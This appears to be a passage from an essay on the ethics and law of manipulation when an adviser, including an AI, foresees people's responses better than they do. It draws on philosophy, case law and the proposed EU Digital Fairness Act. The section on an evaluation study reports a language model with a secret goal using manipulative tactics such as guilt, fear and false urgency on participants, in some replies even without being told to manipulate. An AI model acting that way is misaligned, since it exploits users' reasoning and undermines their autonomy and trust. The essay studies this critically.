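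Whether the second case is manipulation then depends on why the physician chose the survival rate. If she thinks the patient's fear of dying is out of proportion to the risk, and that this wording will bring it down to a reasonable level, Noggle would call it "non-rational counselling", which he thinks is often harmless. If she instead considers the patient's caution sensible and wants his consent because she is short of cases for a study, the same sentence is manipulation.

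This makes sincerity very important. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone if he really believes that his listeners ought to be afraid. He adds that such a person may be worse than someone who only pretends to hold racist beliefs. So on his theory, the fact that an adviser is not manipulative may count for little in the adviser's favour.

### Pressure

Nagging and emotional blackmail don't always lead people astray in this sense, because they can give the target a real reason to comply. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who also write on medical ethics, describe the manipulator as someone who stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and uses calculated pressure to get agreement.

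The physician exerts no pressure in either of the paired cases. She doesn't sulk, threaten to stop treating the patient or suggest that a refusal would disappoint her. But she could still be manipulating the patient in the second case, since most philosophers who connect manipulation with pressure claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people.

Joel Rudinow tried to cover the other ways as well. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, people manipulate by deception or "by playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. He thought pressure was manipulative only when someone aimed it at a weakness that would leave the target unable to resist. On this definition, the physician in the second case does manipulate the patient, because she is counting on a weakness, his susceptibility to the wording.

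### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) also makes weakness central to its theory. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The vulnerabilities include mental shortcuts that nearly everyone uses and one person's particular fears, hopes or money troubles.

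Framing is one of their examples, and the second case fits the definition well. The patient may know that the physician wants him to have the operation, but he doesn't know that her choice of figure is affecting his decision. In the first case, she gives him both figures, which helps correct the bias. Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction among nudges, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, meant to improve people's decisions. They don't count nutrition labels as manipulative, because labels help shoppers think, but they are suspicious of a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level, since this works only on people who don't notice it.

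Unlike Noggle, they don't excuse a manipulator who means well. They argue that manipulation harms the way a person decides even when it leads to a better outcome, although a large enough benefit can sometimes justify the harm. So if the physician frames the odds to calm her patient's exaggerated fear, she is manipulating him according to their theory, but counselling him according to Noggle's.

One objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people often know when someone is manipulating them. Jongepier and Klenk point out that someone can recognise a guilt trip, feel guilty anyway and give in. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the influence and failed, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hardly seems to be hiding anything. Critics have also questioned Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation always damages autonomy.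 Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous.

### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators want and too little to what they fail to care about. For example, a cafeteria manager wants students to eat more salad, and if they reason badly as a result, that is only a side effect. Klenk concludes that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see reasons.

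Under his definition, influence is manipulative unless it meets two conditions. First, the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person. Second, the method does reveal reasons. A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise those reasons and thereby makes them more likely to do what the reasons support. A picture or a display of emotion can sometimes do this, so the method doesn't have to be an argument.

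The physician passes both tests in the first case, assuming she would have tried a diagram if the numbers had confused the patient. In the second case she fails the first test, because she would have quoted the survival rate even if it had taught him nothing, and she would have quoted the fatality rate if that had been more likely to win his consent. The politician who doesn't care about the environment also fails the first test.

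Klenk is stricter about parents than the other theorists are. He thinks they may quite often manipulate young children, because they just want the child to do something and don't take care to explain why. He does not conclude that they are doing wrong. He thinks manipulation becomes less acceptable as the other person becomes more capable of acting on reasons, which would explain why parents should explain more to a ten-year-old than to a toddler. If he is right, many parents are a poor example for the ordinariness objection, since their influence is manipulative but acceptable.

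This does not refute premise (2), because on his theory the parents are manipulative due to their carelessness about reasons, which a parent with the same understanding of the child could avoid. Nor is premise (3) refuted, because the physician does not manipulate her patient in the first case on any of the five theories, although she has every advantage over him that she has in the second. The theorists disagree about the second case because of her method and her motives.

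### The same model under different instructions

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reported nine similar experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The AI model Gemini 3 Pro had a secret goal in each conversation. It tried to change someone's view of a public policy, get them to put more of an imaginary investment into a risky or a safe fund, or make them prefer one of two invented food supplements.

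The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group of participants. With a second group, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then gave them a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

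They defined manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason or weakening it. To measure it, they looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

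The researchers used a second language model, which they had checked against human ratings, to search the policy conversations for these tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of the first model's replies when that model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

The model was equally capable in both groups, just as the physician is in both cases, but the difference in its instructions made manipulative replies more than three times as common in one group. This supports (3). Having a goal was enough to produce some manipulative tactics, even when the model wasn't told to manipulate and was told not to deceive.

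Manipulating more did not reliably make the model more successful. On policy, the model changed people's opinions more than the cards did whether or not it was told to manipulate, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. The results on investments were mostly similar, but telling the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening a preference people already had. On health, the model reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did only when it was told to manipulate. Without that instruction, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference.

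Individual tactics also had mixed results. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the failure to persuade.

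These results are a reason not to infer manipulation from success in producing a decision, since a model's use of these tactics and its success in changing people's minds can each increase without the other. But the eight tactics do not include framing, so a reply that quoted only a survival rate would not have counted as manipulative, nor would one that opened with a woman's savings instead of her sleep. The model also had a secret goal in both groups, so on the theories of Klenk and of Susser and colleagues, it may have been manipulating people in many replies that contained none of the eight tactics.

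### Terms that depend on the person

The gap appears in none of these definitions, but a critic can reply that some of them still depend on it. Susser and colleagues, for example, define a covert influence as one that the target could not easily become aware of, and some people notice more than others, so whether an influence is covert depends partly on the target. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes an earlier theory by Alan Ware, in which one condition of manipulation is that the target doesn't know or doesn't understand how the other person is affecting the choice. Rudinow's "weakness" also varies from person to person, and it is easier to get around people's reasoning when they are tired or know little about the subject.

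Suppose the physician's next patient is a statistician. She quotes him the survival rate with the same hope, but he immediately converts it into a 10% risk of death and sees what she is doing. On the theory of Susser and colleagues, she manipulated the first patient but tried and failed to manipulate the statistician. She used the same words with the same motive, but her advantage over the statistician was smaller because he could see through the wording.

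A much more capable adviser could find weaknesses that no friend or physician would know about, and it could use far more of what it says to influence people without their noticing. Most people can tell when a colleague is flattering them, but hardly anyone could tell that a reply made resigning seem more reasonable because one sentence came at the end instead of the beginning. If the AI in the job example put the sentence there for that reason, it would be exploiting a weakness that the woman could not have discovered by thinking it over. A friend who wrote the same reply without knowing its effect would not be manipulating her.

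This is the best reply the theories allow to the ordinariness objection, and I would not answer it by denying that these terms are relative.

It defeats the claim that the gap is morally irrelevant, because the gap helps determine which acts are manipulative. But it doesn't defeat (3), because if an AI foresaw the effect of every possible sentence and used this to find the explanation the woman would understand best, it would not be exploiting any weakness.

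Noggle's theory gives the reply the least support. His standard is what the influencer thinks would be ideal for the other person, so the other person's ability to notice or resist the influence isn't part of the definition. A sincere adviser therefore doesn't manipulate anyone on his theory, however large the gap. This helps the ordinariness objection, but it also means that an AI with a mistaken idea of a good life could lead many people towards that life without manipulating any of them.

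The reply does apply to Klenk's theory, since whether a method reveals reasons depends on what the listener can understand. In one of Klenk's examples, Kelly wants Bart to vote for the Democratic candidate. Kelly has good reasons but can't get any of them across to Bart because of his other beliefs about whom to trust. Bart likes donkeys, the party's symbol, so Kelly appeals to that and succeeds. Klenk isn't sure whether this is manipulation. An adviser far more capable than its users could often be in Kelly's position, with excellent reasons that they cannot follow. It would then have to leave them unpersuaded or persuade them some other way. Read literally, Klenk's second condition makes even a conscientious adviser manipulative if its explanation fails to reveal reasons, and a larger gap in capability would make such failures more common.

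Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps those that produce more sales or votes. It could settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them, even though nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm cannot manipulate, and others that manipulation does not require intention. The second view is a bigger problem for (3), because almost everything a very capable adviser says may affect people in ways they cannot detect. If intention doesn't matter, some other condition has to separate those effects from manipulation. Klenk's theory supplies one that can be applied to an algorithm, which is whether the system selects its words for how well they reveal reasons or only for how well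 they work.

A defender of the objection could still argue that the gap is only an aggravating factor. Jongepier and Klenk use "aggravating factors" to describe personalisation and opacity, which can make manipulation more effective or harder to resist but are not necessary for it. The argument is plausible on Noggle's theory, but on the theory of Susser and colleagues, the gap in the example of the statistician determined whether the physician succeeded in manipulating her patient at all.

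In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary and that acts resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. The features that matter include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, getting into the target's head and lacking transparency. An adviser with a large prediction gap can do all of these to a greater degree, so its influence can come closer to the clearest examples. But Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, so a closer resemblance would not be enough to condemn an act.

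### Knowing the target

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, suggests a more direct connection between manipulation and understanding the other person. He adapts an example from Rudinow in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he earns a dollar for each car that arrives there. The man deceives the travellers, but Todd doubts that he manipulates them. Even if he told them that an accident had closed the road to Pinsk, they would probably feel duped rather than manipulated when they found out.

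Todd's explanation is that the lie isn't "sophisticated" enough. It requires no special knowledge of the travellers' situation or psychology, since it relies only on the general fact that people trust what others tell them. He gives a similar explanation for why wearing cologne on a date doesn't seem manipulative, but also offers another, that people who go on dates know to expect such things. He also applies the idea to advertising, which usually relies on general facts about human psychology and so may not be manipulative even when it is objectionable.

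This is a problem for the ordinariness objection. If Todd is right, most advertisers don't manipulate their audience because they don't know the individuals in it well enough. We couldn't then infer anything from their case about an AI that did know its users individually. For the same reason, the physician in the second case might not count as manipulative if she knew only how patients in general react to survival rates. If she had learned from years of treating this patient exactly which words would calm him, it would be harder to deny that she was manipulating him.

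Todd offers this as a suspicion about why people hesitate to call certain acts manipulation. It is open to doubt, since Noggle counts plain lies as manipulation, and Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of it. Even if special knowledge is necessary, it is not sufficient. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of someone who recommends a route to a friend because it passes a flea market the friend would enjoy. That takes personal knowledge, but it is good advice. So Todd's suggestion is compatible with (3), but it makes the prediction gap part of what turns some influence into manipulation.

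### When the adviser knows better

Knowing someone well might also count in an adviser's favour. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein allows for this in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016). He regards an act as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. One of his two objections to such acts is that they fail to respect people's autonomy and dignity.

The other is about welfare. People usually know what is good for them better than outsiders do, and manipulators often act in their own interests, so manipulation is likely to leave people worse off. On this view, the norm against manipulation is a generally reliable rule of thumb. Sunstein accepts that it can go wrong when the manipulator is well informed and really cares about the other person.

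A far more capable AI might be such a manipulator. If it understood the woman at the insurance company better than she understood herself, and wanted only what was good for her, the welfare objection would no longer count against manipulating her and might even favour it. A larger gap in capability would then make manipulation less objectionable, contrary to what critics of AI advice suggest. The advice would be just as manipulative, because Sunstein's argument here is about whether manipulation is wrong, not what counts as manipulation.

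However, someone who knows more about a subject does not necessarily know more about another person's life. A physician knows the odds of surviving an operation, but the patient knows how much he dreads it and what he would do with another ten years. The studies of physicians, relatives and digital twins suggest that outsiders are often poor judges of what a particular person wants. On that evidence, Sunstein's assumption that people usually know their own lives best is still sound.

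Suppose an AI adviser did know a woman's interests better than she did. She would still have no easy way to check that it did, or that it cared about them. A self-interested adviser would make the same claims, and the larger the gap in capability, the harder it would be for her to tell a caring adviser from a self-interested one. An adviser that knows better can also usually explain what it knows. Manipulation would give it an advantage only if she could not follow the explanation, or if she followed it and still disagreed. In the second case, she might disagree because she wants something different from her life, which would not be a mistake however much more the adviser knew.

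The autonomy objection applies even when the person doing the influencing knows better. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better, and who feels this more strongly about his career and how he lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In its example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

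## What keeps unequal advice acceptable

A physician who gives her patient both the survival rate and the death rate isn't manipulating him, but the theories of manipulation don't explain why he should believe her figures. He can't check them himself, and he would struggle to tell her apart from a colleague who wants his consent because she needs more patients for a study. He has reason to believe her partly because he doesn't have to rely on her character alone. The law requires her to tell him about the risks, a licensing board can end her career, and he can sue her or ask another doctor.

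This suggests a rival explanation for the cases where premise (2) of the ordinariness objection is true. Ordinary unequal advice may be acceptable because of its safeguards, which are duties, checks or ways out that limit what the stronger party can do with the gap. If so, physicians and teachers do not show that a gap is harmless by itself, because their advice always comes with safeguards. An AI with the same advantages and no safeguards would be a new kind of case.

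### Arrow on medicine

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic account of such safeguards in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). He argued that uncertainty explains why people organise medicine so differently from the sale of ordinary goods. Patients don't know when they will fall ill or what a treatment will do for them. Physicians know much more about treatment, and both sides are aware of this. Patients can't try out an operation before buying it, and they often can't judge it afterwards because they might have recovered anyway.

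In many markets, a seller can profit from knowing more than the buyer. Arrow thought medical ethics and licensing had developed partly to prevent this. American physicians at the time hardly advertised or competed openly on price, and licensing kept untrained practitioners out. People expected physicians' advice about further treatment to be free of self-interest. Arrow observed that they also expected a physician to care about the customer's welfare in a way they would not expect of a salesman. Patients have to hand over much of their freedom of choice to the physician, and these restrictions make it reasonable to do so.

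Milton Friedman had offered a less flattering explanation a year earlier in *Capitalism and Freedom*, arguing that licensing let doctors keep out competitors and raise their own incomes. Both explanations may be partly right, since a rule that protects patients can also protect doctors' incomes. In 1979 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the American Medical Association to end one of the restrictions Arrow described, its limits on members' advertising. American physicians now advertise freely, and few people think this has made their advice to patients manipulative. That safeguard was apparently not essential, though patients may still need enough of the others.

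### Physicians, teachers and parents

Informed consent is the safeguard that bears most directly on a prediction gap. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Nadine Montgomery, a small pregnant woman with diabetes. Her obstetrician knew that diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth, but did not tell Montgomery. The obstetrician thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and she testified that if she told diabetic women about the problem, they would all ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

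The obstetrician had foreseen how her patient, Montgomery, would respond to a fact and had left it out for that reason. The court ruled for Montgomery, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the risks that matter to them. It didn't need to decide whether the omission was manipulation. Under this rule, doctors can still predict how patients will respond, but they may not use the prediction as this obstetrician did.

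Informed consent protects patients less well against selective emphasis, because a surgeon who quotes only the survival rate has, in a sense, disclosed the death rate too. Second opinions help more, and they can help even when nobody notices anything wrong. If one surgeon quotes the survival rate and the next quotes the death rate, the patient has heard both framings.

Liability is a weaker protection against steering, because patients mostly sue when something goes wrong. A man whose surgeon nudged him into a successful operation has little basis for a lawsuit. Patients can also leave a doctor they don't trust, but this is hard to do while they are in the hospital.

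Shared aims matter too. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained auditors to pose as clients of financial advisers. The advisers tended to push actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Like physicians, financial advisers know more than their clients, but these advisers gained from advice that was bad for the client. Physicians who earn a fee for every operation have a similar conflict of interest, which is one reason Arrow thought their professional ethics were so important.

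Children at school have not consented to their teachers' influence and can't easily leave. Instead, other people do much of the checking on teachers. The hesitant student in the scholarship example could show her work to a second teacher, and the scholarship panel will judge her work independently.

The gap in capability is largest between parents and young children, and the formal safeguards are weakest. A four-year-old can't give informed consent, sue, or move to another family. Relatives and teachers may notice if something is badly wrong, and a court can intervene in extreme cases, but most of the protection comes from the parents' love and their aim of raising someone who will no longer need them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults must hold some of children's rights in trust until the children can use them. On this view,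 parents who kept a child dependent in order to stay in charge would wrong the child, even if they did it gently.

Closing the gap in capability protects the child because at twenty she can reconsider, and reject, what her mother told her at six. Good teachers also aim to close the gap with their pupils. But advice can be acceptable without this aim, since cardiologists don't need to teach their patients cardiology. Closing the gap seems to make up for the fact that children, unlike adults, can't consent to the advice or walk away from it.

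### Advertisers

Advertisers owe their audience much less. Nobody expects a shoe company to recommend a rival's shoes, even to a customer they would fit better. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law on how businesses may treat consumers, sellers must not mislead or harass people. But *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) points out that targeting especially vulnerable consumers does not give a seller any extra fiduciary duty.

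As Tarsney noted, people protect themselves from advertisements mainly by expecting some spin and adjusting for it. This works badly for small children and for advertisements that don't look like advertisements.

This makes advertisers the weakest of the four examples, because their influence, where it is acceptable, is acceptable largely because the audience is on guard. People who ask an AI for advice are less guarded. The woman at the insurance company reads the reply as she might read a letter from a well-informed friend. If a recruitment firm had paid for part of it, she would not be getting the loyalty a patient expects from a physician, and she would not be as wary as she is of a billboard.

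### Advice without safeguards

We can test the rival explanation by removing only the safeguards. Suppose the student meets a retired teacher on a train, an hour before the scholarship deadline. The teacher has no employer or professional duties and will never see the student again, and the student has nobody else to ask. The teacher reads the student's essay, foresees that encouragement will make her apply, and tells her truthfully that it is good enough.

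The retired teacher's advice isn't manipulative either, even though it comes without safeguards, so safeguards are not what stops advice from being manipulative. This makes her a better counterexample to premise (3) than the schoolteacher. Safeguards don't guarantee honest advice either, since a surgeon may have a licence, insurance and a signed consent form and still have chosen her words to exploit a patient's fear.

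Safeguards do explain why the student at school can reasonably rely on her teacher's advice. The student on the train is taking a risk, because she can't tell a kind retired teacher from someone who enjoys sending hopeless applicants to be humiliated.

The ordinariness objection can therefore support two different conclusions. One is that an AI's advice need not be manipulative just because the AI knows more, and the point about safeguards doesn't weaken that argument. The other is that we should accept advice from an AI because we accept it from doctors, who also know much more than we do. That argument works only if the AI has safeguards that do a similar job to those on doctors' advice.

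Friends have no licence or insurance, but friendship offers other protections to people who take their advice. A friend of twenty years has a record of past advice and a reputation to lose, and will sooner or later need advice in return.

### Undue influence

Courts have had to decide for centuries when influence between unequal parties makes an agreement unfair. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, sets out the test for undue influence in section 177. The test applies when the weaker party is under the stronger party's control, or when their relationship justifies the weaker party in assuming that the stronger will not act against their welfare. If the stronger party then uses unfair persuasion to bring about an agreement, the weaker party can cancel it.

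The official comments on section 177 address a question much like the one in premise (3). Someone's age, illness or weakness does not create the required relationship by itself, though it can be evidence of one. To decide whether the persuasion was unfair, a court may consider how one-sided the bargain was, whether the weaker party could get independent advice and how susceptible they were to persuasion. None of these factors is decisive, and the court must ultimately decide whether the means of persuasion seriously impaired the person's free and competent judgment.

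English judges once came closer to treating inequality itself as a ground for cancelling a contract. In 1974, in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy*, Lord Denning proposed a general principle of "inequality of bargaining power" to help an elderly farmer who had mortgaged his house to support his son's failing company. The farmer won, but the other two judges relied on undue influence. In 1985, in the House of Lords, Lord Scarman questioned whether the law needed Denning's principle.

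The modern English rules come from *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, a 2001 House of Lords decision on eight appeals heard together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business, and later said he had used undue influence to get her signature.

Lord Nicholls explained that the person who alleges undue influence has to prove it, but that she can do so without direct evidence of what was said in private. She has to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party in managing her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for explanation. A court will then normally infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it, which lawyers describe as a shift in the burden of proof.

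In some relationships, including those between parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, the law presumes that the stronger party had influence and doesn't let that party argue otherwise. But it presumes that the influence was undue only if the transaction also looks suspicious. Lord Nicholls said the law would be "rightly open to ridicule" if it presumed undue influence behind every child's Christmas present to a parent, or every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fee.

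These rules fit premise (3) on its weaker reading. Inequality helps determine how much the stronger party must explain, but it does not make a bargain voidable. The rules also give less weight to capability than critics of AI advice do. Because they are triggered by trust, they could protect a wife who left all the decisions to her husband, even if she understood finance better than he did. A brilliant stranger who sells her a car would not trigger them, despite the larger gap in capability, because she has no such relationship with the seller.

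Lord Nicholls also warned against relying too much on independent advice. He said that someone may fully understand what she is signing and still be acting under undue influence. A solicitor can explain to a wife that she might lose her house, but this may not help if she is really signing because she can't face saying no to her husband.

The law of undue influence would offer little help to the woman at the insurance company. She might meet the trust requirement if she had come to rely on the AI for all her important decisions. But a resignation is not a suspicious transaction, and it doesn't enrich the AI or its developer. A court could intervene much more easily if the same AI had talked her into lending her savings to the company that made it.

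### Domination

Everything so far concerns what advisers do with their advantage. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can have a complaint even when a stronger party does nothing. In his main example, a slave has a kindly master who never interferes with him. The slave may live much as he likes, but only because of the master's goodwill, which the master could withdraw tomorrow without answering to anyone. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, with no check that forces him to consider the other's interests.

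Pettit's account supports an objection to AI advice that the theories of manipulation do not. He counts manipulation, including the deceptive or non-rational shaping of people's beliefs and desires, as a form of interference alongside coercion. An adviser that could steer its users at will, with nobody to stop it, would therefore dominate them, including the woman at the insurance company, even if every answer it gave was scrupulous and its advice was excellent.

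Defenders of the ordinariness objection can accept this without weakening it, because domination is a different wrong from manipulation. The kindly master dominates his slave but isn't manipulating him. A child who throws a tantrum to get sweets may be manipulating her father, though she has no such power over him. If critics are worried about unchecked power, then "manipulative" is the wrong word for the advice, and nobody could find the fault by studying the advice alone. That would be a real concession by the critics, but it would also make conclusion (6) much less important in practice than it appears.

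Pettit's account is about people and groups who hold power over others, and a chatbot may not be the kind of thing that can hold such power. The developer is a better candidate, because it can change a model overnight, and users might never find out that the model's career advice now favored different choices.

It also matters how much power the developer really has. The woman can close the window and ask her sister. No experiment has yet found an AI with the foresight assumed in the example, and without it the developer has limited power over any one of her decisions. But the developer may have considerable power over millions of decisions taken together, since a small bias in each would add up.

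Some philosophers deny that domination is a separate harm. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that the likelihood of interference is what reduces people's freedom, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away little of it. On their view, an AI adviser's power would matter only to the extent that someone was likely to abuse it. In practice, though, the two sides mostly recommend the same thing. Checks on a powerful adviser make abuse less likely and make its power answerable to someone, and neither view requires the adviser to know less.

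### Digital asymmetry

A group of European consumer lawyers, including Natali Helberger and Hans-W. Micklitz, argue that inequality between companies and consumers online is itself a source of unfairness. They challenge EU consumer law's assumption that the "average consumer" is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on such a consumer, with an exception for groups who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

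Helberger and colleagues think this exception has become the rule. They describe digital vulnerability as "a universal state of defencelessness" caused by how online markets work. Companies record what people do, test different designs on them, and build "persuasion profiles", which are estimates of how strongly different methods of influence will affect a particular person. Careful, well-educated adults have these profiles too. Helberger and colleagues conclude that using technology to make consumers vulnerable is the clearest example of an unfair practice.

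In *EU Consumer Protection 2.0*, Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues (2021) had already proposed turning the idea of universal vulnerability into a legal concept, "digital asymmetry", as the later report *Digital fairness for consumers* explains.

A persuasion profile is a commercial example of a prediction gap, so if these profiles worked well, Helberger and colleagues would be right about nearly everyone. The experiments on personalisation and digital twins suggest that they work rather poorly on individuals. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on profiles. A company can test forty versions of a cancellation page and keep the one that loses the fewest customers without understanding any individual customer. This is a power gap, because the company controls the setting in which people choose, and it affects both careful and careless users.

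Some lawyers think that calling everyone vulnerable goes too far. Helberger and colleagues cite Norbert Reich, who wanted to keep vulnerability separate from mere weakness so the concept would not become too broad. If everyone is vulnerable all the time, the word no longer distinguishes the people who need the most help, such as a confused widower who has signed up for six subscriptions.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) published the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* in May, shortly before the EU proposed new legislation. The brief described digital asymmetry as the root of the problem and asked for three changes that bear on it. Companies' duty of professional diligence would become a duty of "digital professional diligence", which they would breach by exploiting digital asymmetry or vulnerability. The law would ban designs that systematically subject users to the provider's commercial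 interests. Companies would also have to show that their designs do not exploit asymmetry, instead of leaving consumers to prove that they do.

The first demand makes it wrong to *exploit* an asymmetry, so even these critics do not say that a company behaves unfairly merely by knowing more than its customers. Their third demand, on the burden of proof, sets them apart. They support it with a passage from a 2024 article by Micklitz and colleagues, in which the trader must provide an explanation only once there is some indication of an unfair practice. That is close to the rule in *Etridge*, where no inference arises without a suspicious transaction. But the demand in the policy brief has no such condition, so every company with an online interface would have to be ready to prove its innocence.

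### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the text. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) report German researchers' reactions in *Digitalregeln*, where Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls the proposal the biggest reform of consumer law in twenty years.

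The proposal comes closest to the scholars' demands on manipulation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid all traders from designing online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". A similarly worded ban now covers only online platforms. A blacklist would also ban ten specific tricks outright. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) gives examples such as presenting a refusal to buy as the wrong choice, or repeatedly asking people to reconsider a decision they have made. The law firm also describes a general duty of fairness by design, though the proposal attaches no specific procedures to it.

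Besides age, disability and credulity, the Commission's Article 5(3) would count as a source of vulnerability any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. This recognises that events such as a bereavement can make a person vulnerable, but the average consumer remains the normal standard. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect such states and adapt to them.

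The Commission also dropped a rule that would have come closer to banning the exploitation of a prediction gap. In its impact assessment, it favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 does not contain this ban. It would forbid advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses specially protected data, such as information about health or religion.

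#### Burden of proof

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists reversing the burden of proof among five measures on which the Commission had consulted. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, asked in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that companies have to prove their compliance whenever consumers signalled possible misconduct.

Instead, the Commission mainly proposed better access to evidence. Under Article 34, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), courts and authorities could order a company to disclose how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. That would help because the evidence that a company chose a design for its manipulative effect is usually on the company's own servers, though someone would still have to make the case against the company.

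Consumers would find it easier to claim compensation if the Commission itself had already found a breach. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* explains that national courts hearing those claims would have to treat the breach as established. This would apply only to large companies and to practices that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states.

The German online retailers' association, bevh, complains in *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026) that traders will have to prove they did not know that an advertising audience included vulnerable customers. This complaint is hard to reconcile with Articles 12 and 13, which require "reasonable certainty" before a trader is at fault and expressly state that traders need not process extra data to find out who is vulnerable.

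However, the association does identify a drawback of such rules. A company can reliably avoid exploiting people's weaknesses only if it knows what they are. A strict duty to protect vulnerable customers could therefore push it to learn more about all of its customers, which would widen the prediction gap the duty was supposed to make safe.

#### Paid recommendations by AI agents

The part of the proposal most relevant to AI advice is Article 26, which covers software agents that make contracts for consumers. On first use, consumers would choose whether the agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only some, or none. According to William Fry, if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation regardless of that choice.

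William Fry compares the rule to a duty of loyalty, an agent's obligation to put its client first. A physician's loyalty goes further. Patients expect her not to let a payment influence her advice at all, while Article 26 lets the agent make a paid recommendation as long as it discloses the payment. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, cites Busch's view that this duty should stop AI agents becoming "double agents". Busch isn't a detached observer, since the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work on AI agents. According to the Czech report, lawyers are unsure whether a commission that arrives only after a completed sale would count as payment for proposing the contract. If it would not, companies could avoid the rule by paying only after the sale.

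There is also evidence that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look gave them suggestions, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The confirmation that Article 26 requires gives consumers a chance to stop and think, but no guidance on how much to discount the advice.

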